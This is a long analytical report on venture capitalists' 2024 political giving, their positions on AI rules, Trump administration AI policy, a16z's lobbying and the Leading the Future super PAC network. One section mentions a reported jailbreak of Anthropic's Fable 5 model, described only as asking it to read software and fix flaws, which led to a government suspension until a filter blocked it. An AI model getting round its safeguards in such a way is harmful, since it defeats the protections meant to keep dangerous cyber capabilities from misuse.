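Venture capitalists as a group still gave mostly to Democrats in 2024. Axios' newsletter *Pro Rata* (2024), published the day after the election, put the Democrats' share of their donations at over 70%, using data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. Kamala Harris received the most, followed by Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. For the 2020 election, the industry had given a record $69.7 million by 23 October, according to the same nonprofit, then called the Center for Responsive Politics. WRAL TechWire reported that 79% of that money went to Democrats. The Democrats' share therefore fell by at most nine percentage points, though both figures predate the final filings, which can include large late gifts.

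WIRED looked only at the 20 venture firms that donated most in 2024 and found that they gave Democrats about twice as much as they gave Republicans. Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication whose founder also worked at Thiel's Founders Fund, counted donations by the most influential venture capitalists. By 19 June, a month before a16z's founders endorsed Trump, they had given Democrats $11.9 million and Republicans $2.8 million.

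Pirate Wires also found that over 11 years these prominent investors had given Democrats only 20% more than Republicans, a split of about 55 to 45, which made them less solidly Democratic than the industry's reputation suggests. Their giving to Republicans had also dropped sharply since 2021 and 2022. Thiel alone spent $15 million backing the Republican Blake Masters in Arizona's 2022 Senate race. When a donor that large sits out the next election, the industry appears to move left even if no investor's views have changed.

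Donations from the very rich, by contrast, favored Republicans in 2024. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) searched the top 1,000 donors to federal elections for the 100 richest Americans on Forbes' lists, and found that more than 80% of what these people spent on the 2024 federal elections went to Republicans. Billionaires who had made their money in technology or finance gave $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, but $509 million more to Republicans in 2024.

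It is unclear from the Post's wording whether the $509 million includes the $294 million Elon Musk spent in 2024. Even if it does, the others gave Republicans about $215 million more than they gave Democrats, so Musk cannot account for the whole swing.

But neither figure is specific to venture capital. Andreessen's fortune of about $2 billion is far too small to put him in the top 100. The technology and finance group includes software founders and Wall Street traders as well as startup investors. Thomas Peterffy, one of the donors the Post interviewed, made his $57 billion from an electronic brokerage and backed Trump for the sake of the economy in general.

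Other analyses also found that billionaires gave mostly to Republicans, though by different margins. Americans for Tax Fairness, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, found that the top 100 billionaire families sent 70% of their 2024 political money, about $1.84 billion, to committees backing Republicans, Fortune (2026) reported. That implies a total of about $2.6 billion, roughly twice what the Post's 100 richest people spent, so the two lists must contain different people. Americans for Tax Fairness probably ranked families by how much they gave, while the Post ranked people by wealth. A New York Times analysis of some 300 billionaire families found that they gave Republicans five dollars for every dollar they gave Democrats, according to Newser's *A Look at How Billionaires Are Quietly Swaying Elections*.

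### Why the counts disagree

Suppose a venture industry has 100 partners. At every election, 80 of them give $10,000 each to Democrats and 20 give $10,000 each to Republicans. Before the next election, two of the Democratic donors switch sides and each give $2 million to a Republican super PAC, a committee that can accept donations of any size. The other 98 partners give the same as before.

| What is counted | Democratic share before | Democratic share after |
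|---|---|---|
| Donors | 80% | 78% |
| All dollars | 80% | 16% |
| Dollars, leaving out super PACs | 80% | 80% |

Total political donations, including those to super PACs, make the venture industry look as if it went Republican, but a count of donors shows that only two moved. Leaving out super PACs hides even those two, because it removes their money from the data.

American law makes such gaps likely. In 2024 a person could give a candidate only $3,300 each for the primary and the general election. Donors could give far more through committees that share the money among a candidate and party organisations, which is how Sacks could charge up to $300,000 a person for his Trump fundraiser. Only super PACs could accept unlimited donations.

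Another reason Andreessen and Horowitz are hard to classify is that they publicly endorsed Trump but gave far more to committees with no fixed party than to a pro-Trump group. According to the Brennan Center, in the 2024 cycle they gave $70 million to crypto super PACs such as Fairshake, which supports pro-crypto candidates of either party, and $7 million to the pro-Trump Right for America. By July 2024 a16z had given Fairshake $44 million, and the official records credited half to each founder. Fortune noted that this helped put both men among the ten biggest donors of the cycle.

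*Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) leaves out that $44 million because it counts only gifts that people made in their own names. It uses federal filings from 2020 to 20 September 2024. Two Democrats ranked highest, Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn and partner at the venture firm Greylock) and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), who had each given more than $55 million. Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next. The period covers more than one election, so Thiel's rank is weak evidence of what he did in 2024.

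Many figures for "tech" mostly describe employees. About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the 2024 cycle, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). The sector includes hundreds of thousands of engineers and very few venture capitalists. Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* contrasts the leaders of Meta, Google and Apple, who stood near Trump at his inauguration, with their workers, who had overwhelmingly backed Democrats.

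The best direct evidence on switching comes from the Los Angeles Times, which followed the same donors from one election to the next. In eight Silicon Valley cities, only about 3% of those who gave to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle. The paper published this in June 2024, before most of the well-known endorsements, and it excluded San Francisco, where many investors live. Most of these donors were probably not investors. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to show a general change of party.

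*Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing*, by Wu, Symitsi and Bozos, found that the average venture partner leaned mildly Democratic between 2000 and 2021. It scored each partner by subtracting donations to Democrats from donations to Republicans and dividing by the sum of the two, which gives a range from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). A partner who gives 90% to Democrats scores −0.8 whether the total is $10,000 or $10 million, so a huge gift has no extra weight. The data stop before the supposed realignment, so they are only a baseline for testing the idea that a few large donors moved while most people did not.

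Reilly Steel, a legal scholar, tracked the political donations of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies. Between 2001 and 2022, the share he classed as conservative fell from about half to 35%, and the share he classed as liberal rose to 45%, mainly because younger liberals replaced older conservatives. Technology moved further left than most industries. When Steel extended the data to 2024, the average executive had not moved back to the right, although he mentions Andreessen as the sort of example that led people to expect it. The average dollar donated, however, leaned right throughout, and more so after about 2012.

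Steel's standard score is fixed for each person's lifetime, so it cannot show a change in ideology like Andreessen's. Steel repeated the analysis with scores that can change over time and got much the same result.

Donation records may also miss quiet supporters of Trump, because anyone can look up a donor's name. Sacks said in June 2024 that "there's a lot of preference falsification going on in Silicon Valley", meaning that people hid their real views. The venture capitalist Bradley Tusk made a similar point about earlier elections in an interview with Mathews (2024), in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*. He said that some investors might have supported Trump in 2016, but nearly everyone publicly backed the Democrats. Some of the apparent shift in 2024 could therefore have been investors voicing support they already had. Another investor told Mathews that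 he or she would not back Harris publicly because the women at the fund might face online attacks. Almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters, whose ballots were secret, voted against Trump, according to Fortune (2025), but few of them were investors.

### The investors who stayed with the Democrats

Leslie Feinzaig, who runs the venture firm Graham & Walker, started VCs for Kamala in July 2024. She is an independent voter, and NPR (2024) described her as not especially well known in the industry. She was frustrated that the loudest investors had begun to sound as if they spoke for everyone. ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation?* reported that more than 700 venture capitalists had signed by September.

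Signing a list takes much less commitment than donating, and 700 people are a minority of an industry with thousands of firms. But the list shows that support for Harris was common and that investors were willing to say so publicly. The signers who spoke to ABC News did not cite AI rules among their reasons. David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners acknowledged that Trump's policies might raise profits and share prices, but thought that inequality, war and global warming would hurt companies over the long periods he invests for. Stephen DeBerry of the Bronze Venture Fund saw the choice as between chaos and stability. He rejected a16z's claim to speak for "little tech", given the firm's size, but shared its worry about powerful companies controlling their regulators.

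Investors within the same firm took different sides. John O'Farrell, a general partner at a16z, pledged his support to Harris after the firm's founders endorsed Trump. At Sequoia, Doug Leone gave $1 million to America PAC and Shaun Maguire gave $500,000, while their longtime colleague Michael Moritz wrote in the Financial Times that tech leaders who backed Trump were making a big mistake. Sequoia took no side as a firm. Counting each firm as supporting one party would therefore misclassify some of its partners.

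Some founders resented a16z's endorsement because it came from the firm itself. Merci Grace, a former venture capitalist who had led growth at Slack, wrote that she felt "betrayed". But Anu Duggal, who was hosting more than 100 female founders that week, told Mathews that the subject hardly came up. However, Wu and colleagues found that a venture firm was about 13% more likely to invest in a company whose chief executive shared its partners' politics, and that these investments were less likely to end in a successful sale or stock market listing.

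Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and an early investor in OpenAI, were the most prominent investors behind Harris. Both rejected Trump even though they agreed with part of the case for him. They had sharply criticised Lina Khan, the competition regulator whom a16z also disliked.

On AI, Hoffman accepts some oversight but wants developers to move quickly. Inflection, an AI company he co-founded, signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023. In *Superagency*, his January 2025 book with Greg Beato, he argues that companies should release AI gradually, learn from how people use it and correct problems as they appear. He is wary of rules that try to anticipate every harm. His position differs from Andreessen's, but also from that of SB 1047's supporters, who wanted developers to test for the worst harms before release.

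Khosla has been as impatient as Andreessen with people who want to slow AI down. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Khosla blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism and said they could have set back the technology's benefits. But he disagreed with Andreessen about open-weight models. In March 2024 he asked Andreessen on X whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Khosla's main worry was China. Andreessen also feared China, but Khosla concluded that the United States should keep its best models secret.

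### Opposition to AI rules in both parties

Ron Conway opposed AI safety legislation but stayed with the Democrats, endorsing Harris in July 2024. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* reports that he had supported both Newsom and Wiener before he opposed SB 1047.

Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, left the group that August over its support for a Republican. Its network had bought $12 million of advertising for Senator Sherrod Brown's challenger in Ohio just as Conway was about to meet Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, to discuss a bill the crypto industry wanted. According to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), Conway sent a furious email to a16z's founders and other crypto investors. A year later he joined them in Leading the Future, which copied Fairshake's methods.

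Conway gave the new network $500,000 on 21 October 2025, the same amount he had given Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings. The money almost certainly went to Think Big, the network's arm that supports Democrats, because the Republican arm had raised only $250,000 in total and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* does not list Conway among the lead committee's top donors, even though it lists a $100,000 gift from the AI company Perplexity. Conway could therefore oppose AI rules alongside Andreessen without paying for Republican campaigns, as he had objected to doing in Ohio.

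The table sorts the main investors by both questions. It includes Musk and Moskovitz, who are better known as founders, because they hold positions that few venture capitalists took publicly.

| Investor | Party support in 2024 | Stance on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Trump | Against; funds Leading the Future |
| Horowitz | Trump, but also promised a gift to Harris | Against; funds Leading the Future |
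| Lonsdale | Trump; gave $1 million to America PAC | Against; backs Leading the Future |
| Sacks | Trump | Against; later Trump's adviser on AI |
| Musk | Trump | For regulation; supported SB 1047 |
| Conway | Harris | Against SB 1047; backs Leading the Future |
| Tan | Active in San Francisco's Democratic politics | Against SB 1047 |
| Khosla | Harris | Against slowing AI; wary of open-weight models |
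| Hoffman | Harris | For light rules, revised as problems appear |
| Moskovitz | Harris | For safeguards; funds AI safety research |

How these people voted was not a reliable guide to their views on AI rules. Musk supported SB 1047, according to Fortune, calling it a "tough call" but arguing that AI should be regulated like any other technology that puts the public at risk. The largest Democratic donors included both Moskovitz, who with his wife has funded much of the research on AI safety through their philanthropy, and Hoffman, who wanted fewer rules than advocates of that research did.

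These ten people are not a representative sample of the industry, and nobody has measured its views on AI rules the way OpenSecrets tracks its donations. The closest substitute is the NVCA's request, on behalf of hundreds of firms, for a veto of SB 1047. Since more than 70% of venture capitalists' donations that year went to Democrats, the association must have been speaking for many firms whose partners backed Harris. Some of them may have disagreed with the request or never read the bill. But no comparable group of venture firms campaigned for SB 1047, while hundreds of investors organised against Trump within weeks. Opposition to the bill was probably much more widespread in the industry than support for Trump.

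Newcomer's *Crypto, Antitrust and 'American Dynamism' on the Ballot* described the two camps' differences on technology policy during the campaign as "actually pretty narrow". Surveys suggest that technology entrepreneurs hold liberal views on most subjects but conservative views on regulation. Steel asks whether people with these views might push the Democrats to the right on regulation as they become more important to the party. The House Democrats who wrote against SB 1047 had already taken the industry's side. According to Transformer, Google was a major donor to three of them, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna.

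## What did they get from the Trump administration?

The investors who backed Trump were a minority of their industry, but their candidate won. By early 2025 several of their friends and former colleagues had government jobs, and Andreessen could call the president. They most wanted Congress to pass preemption, a federal law overriding state AI rules, but that proved much harder to get. In 2026 the administration began deciding who could use the most advanced models, which Biden had never done.

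### Appointments and first orders

In December 2024 Trump named David Sacks his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks recruited Sriram Krishnan as a senior policy adviser on AI. Krishnan had been a general partner at a16z from 2021 until that November, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Scott Kupor, the a16z partner who wrote the 2016 guide to venture capital economics, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

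Andreessen took no full-time post, but he said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping to choose staff and shape policy. He later joined the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs.

a16z had hardly been shut out before. In the July 2024 podcast, which Techdirt quotes at length, Horowitz said the partners had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. He complained that they could not see Biden himself, or the chair of the SEC after at least six requests. Trump, by contrast, had given them a three-hour dinner.

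On his first day in office, Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, as the partners had hoped. They had discussed this with him at that dinner, but he would probably have done it without them, since he had already promised it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before they endorsed him. Three days later he signed a replacement directing officials to undo what agencies had done under Biden's order and write a national AI plan. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this as effectively ending safety testing requirements, although Biden's order had never required the tests.

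In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. Andreessen had made the same argument in 2023, when he called people who stood to profit from AI regulation "bootleggers". But Vance didn't need to learn it from a16z. He had been a venture capitalist himself, and he had said much the same at a Senate hearing in July 2024, before he joined Trump's ticket.

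In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had tested models only by agreement with the companies that made them, and it continued to do so under the new name.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises its three aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership abroad. a16z had sent the White House recommendations for the plan, and much of it matched what Andreessen had asked for in 2023. Officials encouraged developers to release open-weight models, promised quicker permits for data centres and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Three weeks later, a16z's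 Martin Casado and Anjney Midha celebrated the change in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), whose introduction describes it as a move "from 'pause AI' to 'win the AI race'".

But the plan also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it supported research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Anthropic, which a16z regards as an opponent, had asked for government testing. One of the three orders Trump signed with the plan fits poorly with Andreessen's 2023 warning against letting the "thought police" control AI. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for its largest customers.

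Outside AI, the investors did well on crypto. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, and in July Trump signed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Biden's budget proposal to tax unrealized gains was dropped. On other issues Trump disappointed them. His Federal Trade Commission kept Lina Khan's merger guidelines, and in September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers, which Google can afford far more easily than a startup can.

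### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to people who used AI, but they could not have enforced a law like SB 53. Congress offered no federal safety standard to replace such laws. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

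Republicans chose the tax bill because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But every clause in a budget bill has to concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

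The ban divided Trump's party. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, along with populist commentators and child safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for artists and children. She abandoned it a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

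The ban was less unpopular among senators than the vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. In a 2026 a16z podcast with his colleague Matt Perault, *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, said the ban "almost got done". He called it the right policy and thought people had misunderstood it. The ban had passed the House, and for a day its supporters had a compromise that might have passed the Senate. But they could not keep even their own side united behind a ban with no federal rules attached.

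They tried again that autumn with the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. In November Andreessen wrote on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". He had some reason to worry, since by Perault's count state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 200, and they introduced roughly 1,500 more in 2026. Perault says the first draft of a Tennessee bill would have made using AI for licensed work, such as law or medicine, a crime of the same class as murder.

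But very few of these bills concerned frontier models. By the end of 2025, only California and New York had passed broad safety laws for them, both aimed at the largest developers. The patchwork of state laws is a real problem for a startup that sells a chatbot or hiring software in every state, but it is a weak argument against California's SB 53.

The second attempt failed in December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

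### What an order can do to state law

In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to look for ways to override state rules with federal ones. Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had to draft a proposal for Congress that would leave child safety laws alone.

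None of this repeals a state law. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, not a statute. An agency can override state rules only where Congress has given it the power, and Congress has given no agency clear power over how companies develop AI. The executive branch also can't freely add conditions to money Congress has already granted. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but companies have to obey the law until a judge agrees.

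In court the government would have to show that a state law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution. a16z had been promoting one such argument, based on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have held that this bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. The Supreme Court made such a violation harder to prove in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. Like that law, SB 53 applies equally to companies inside and outside California. In a discussion with Hendrix (2025), *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, Fordham law professor Olivier Sylvain said he expected courts to reject the order outright.

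In spring 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This argument differs from a16z's, and the law covers discrimination by automated systems rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado's governor was already planning to revise the law.

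The order probably worked better as a threat. Trump's officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah and other states to weaken or drop AI bills, and a small state may not want to risk losing its broadband money over such a bill. Democratic states were harder to pressure. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a weakened version of the RAISE Act later in December. By May 2026 even OpenAI was seeking state AI rules, and people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved.

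Only Congress could give the investors a lasting result. In mid-December a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, and in 2026 the White House sent Congress a short framework covering children, communities, copyright and censorship. Perault was pleased that the framework contained little about how companies develop AI. He and McCune wanted the law to punish harmful uses instead, which a16z calls "regulate use, not development".

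The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* points out that a bill going through the normal process would need Democratic votes, including seven in the Senate at the time. McCune said Democrats wanted something like SB 53 in the package, and Perault answered that a16z would strongly oppose it. The firm was willing to offer better enforcement of civil rights law, stronger protection for children online and a permanent legal basis for CAISI. But it refused what Democrats most wanted on safety, which may have kept it from getting the national rule it had spent a year pursuing.

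### How much influence did a16z have?

a16z first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, initially on crypto and defence purchasing. Its spending reached $3.53 million in 2025, about double the year before and far more than other venture capital firms spent. In the first quarter of 2026 it reported $660,000, about a quarter below its average for 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. These are modest sums by the standards of the largest technology companies. Meta alone spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

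The best account of what a16z got for its money is a Bloomberg investigation from February 2026. Its opening, on Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), describes the firm as "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican aides considering AI policy, who would call McCune. In *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), one former White House official says a16z could in effect veto nearly any AI proposal.

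That remark comes from one unnamed person. A White House spokesman said only Trump had a veto over policy, and McCune agreed Trump made the decisions, though both would be expected to say so. Other groups have since repeated the claim, but they cite Bloomberg and add no evidence. The claim is also too strong, because a firm that can block a proposal in the White House still can't make Congress pass one, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing AI models that Sacks had tried to stop.

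There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a16z helped shape particular measures. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was the first outsider called about putting the state-law ban in the defence bill. He supported the idea at once and helped coordinate Sacks, Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. A person close to the White House said a16z had also helped draft the December order, which relies on the firm's argument about interstate commerce. These sources are anonymous too, but they describe specific actions, and the text of the order fits what they say.

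Agreement alone would prove little, because other companies wanted many of the same things.

| Result | Who else wanted it | Evidence of a16z's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump, since December 2023, and many Republicans | The partners discussed it with Trump after he had promised it |
| Federal support for open-weight models | Meta and many university researchers | Written recommendations, and a former partner on the White House staff |
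| Action against state AI laws | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Aides' accounts of the defence bill and the December order |
| A weaker RAISE Act in New York | OpenAI and other technology companies | Paid lobbyists and direct talks with the bill's sponsor |

a16z differed from the larger companies mainly in how little it would accept. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers they could compromise on federal standards, while a16z rejected any proposal that put significant new duties on developers. Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, explained that large companies have the lawyers and budgets to live with a compromise and small ones don't. That is a sensible objection to a rule that covers everyone, but it has little force against one that exempts small companies.

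Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored the New York bill, had agreed that the strictest duties should fall only on the largest developers, and he asked a16z where to draw the line. He says the firm proposed treating any company with up to $50 billion a year in AI revenue as small. That is 100 times the $500 million threshold above which California's SB 53 imposes its fullest duties. Bores concluded that a16z's proposal would have exempted every company in the world. OpenAI's revenue was far below $50 billion at the time, so the proposal would have protected one of a16z's largest holdings as well as its startups.

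### The testing order

The politics of AI safety changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited its release to about 50 organisations. Anthropic then wanted to give access to about 70 more, and the White House objected on security grounds, though no law gave it the power to stop the company. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI and helped write the Action Plan, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

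Officials then spent weeks on an executive order to make the process more regular. Under the May draft, agencies would set up a voluntary system through which developers could give the government models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. The draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

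The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way. Sacks had left his job as AI adviser in March but still attended briefings, and earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose the order. He phoned Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official as saying that he did so "unbeknownst to anybody". Sacks warned Trump that companies might come to treat a voluntary review as a licence, that the review would slow American developers while China caught up, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

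Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to the president around that time, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied any part in the decision and said Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. An Axios source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so Sacks may have been telling Trump what he already wanted to hear.

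Investors had also attacked Biden's order for what it might become, so Sacks was at least consistent with them. McCune and Perault had taken the argument further in their podcast. Perault compares voluntary testing to licensing when companies that pass get a valuable benefit, such as protection from lawsuits, because a startup that cannot afford the test competes at a disadvantage. This is a fair worry where the benefit is large, but the May draft offered no protection from lawsuits and covered only models with advanced cyber capabilities, which few startups could build.

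Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who supported the order, admitted that 90 days was a long time in this industry and that officials could use their power over early access to favour particular companies. But they argued that if the order were cancelled, officials would still intervene in AI, through private calls and without fixed rules.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. That week his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him to require tests of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind the 2023 pause letter, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

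Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after he had dropped it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a leaked draft. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. In the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, those 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The order kept the draft's ban on mandatory licensing. Sacks had won the shorter review and the twelve-day delay.

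### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone.

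Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter ordering the suspension gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic complied but said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

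The Wall Street Journal reported that the decision followed conversations between Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, and officials including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique.

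Commerce used export controls for the June directive, and the agencies designing the "voluntary" testing system still had until August to finish it. Some commentators nevertheless describe the directive as that system in action. *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the 2 June order had really created compulsory approval. Ball is right about how the government behaved, but not about the legal basis.

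The directive is also imperfect evidence of how Trump would treat the whole industry. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, so some people suspected retaliation. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies that month, and OpenAI had no comparable dispute with Trump.

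### What the investors said about it

Sacks defended the June directive. He said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In a post reprinted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked for regulation, and that the company was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small".

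This is hard to reconcile with his call to Trump three weeks earlier, in May, when he thought a voluntary 90-day review came too close to licensing. The order he supported in June was compulsory and took a product off the market with no published standard for getting it back. He could say that an emergency differs from a routine review, and that officials were dealing with a specific flaw. But by holding the developer responsible for every gap in its safeguards, "big or small", he also rejected a16z's principle of regulating use, not development. Few supporters of SB 1047, which asked only for reasonable care, had gone that far.

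Andreessen said much less. In June he published a satirical post that argued both for and against AI regulation and mocked the large compliance industry it might create. The post reached no single conclusion, according to the crypto news site Coinlive. Techdirt, which is very critical of Andreessen and Horowitz, found no public sign that either regretted supporting Trump. The two had attacked Biden's policies at far greater length in 2024.

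Trump's officials came much closer than Biden's to using the powers the investors had feared. Andreessen had predicted that Biden's reporting rules would lead to a cartel of approved companies, but in June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. McCune and Perault define licensing as needing government approval to release a model, and by that definition Anthropic needed a licence.

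In 2024, Horowitz objected to rules for dangers that nobody had yet seen, but said that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them". Mythos had shown a dangerous ability, so he could accept controls on it and still reject Biden's order without contradicting himself. That would not explain why he and Andreessen said so little about controls with no published rules, the same problem they had complained about in crypto.

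They may also have had less influence by then. Krishnan left the White House in June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that power over AI policy was moving from him and Sacks to a wider group that included Lutnick. An investor who disliked the June directive might have preferred to complain privately to the president, who still took his calls. Ball, who had also worked for Trump, criticised the administration publicly throughout.

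Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By August Sacks was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A DMV publishes its requirements and licenses anyone who meets them, but the directive that Sacks defended gave Anthropic no such requirements to meet in June.

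## What is Leading the Future, and what did its money achieve?

While a16z's lobbyists were asking Congress to override state AI laws, its founders were paying to influence who got elected to Congress. In August 2025, they helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that announced a $100 million fund for the 2026 elections. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who support them.

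*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the two consultants who run Leading the Future, one from each party. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was Mitt Romney's digital director and heads Targeted Victory, whose clients include the Republican National Committee. They said they were answering "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. Safety groups had lobbied for bills such as SB 1047, but in August 2025 they had no comparable election fund.

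The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money. Think Big spends it on Democratic races, and American Mission spends it on Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's tracker of the filings.

The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. Unlike a super PAC, a nonprofit does not have to name its donors. NOTUS, a Washington news site, explains that a nonprofit can run an advertisement that names a candidate and attacks their record on AI. As long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total.

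### The crypto model

The founders copied Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that a16z had helped to fund. Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman.

Fairshake began by raising more money than most candidates could match and making sure they knew about it. Crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on 67 congressional races in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Leading the Future likewise announced its $100 million before naming any candidate to support or oppose.

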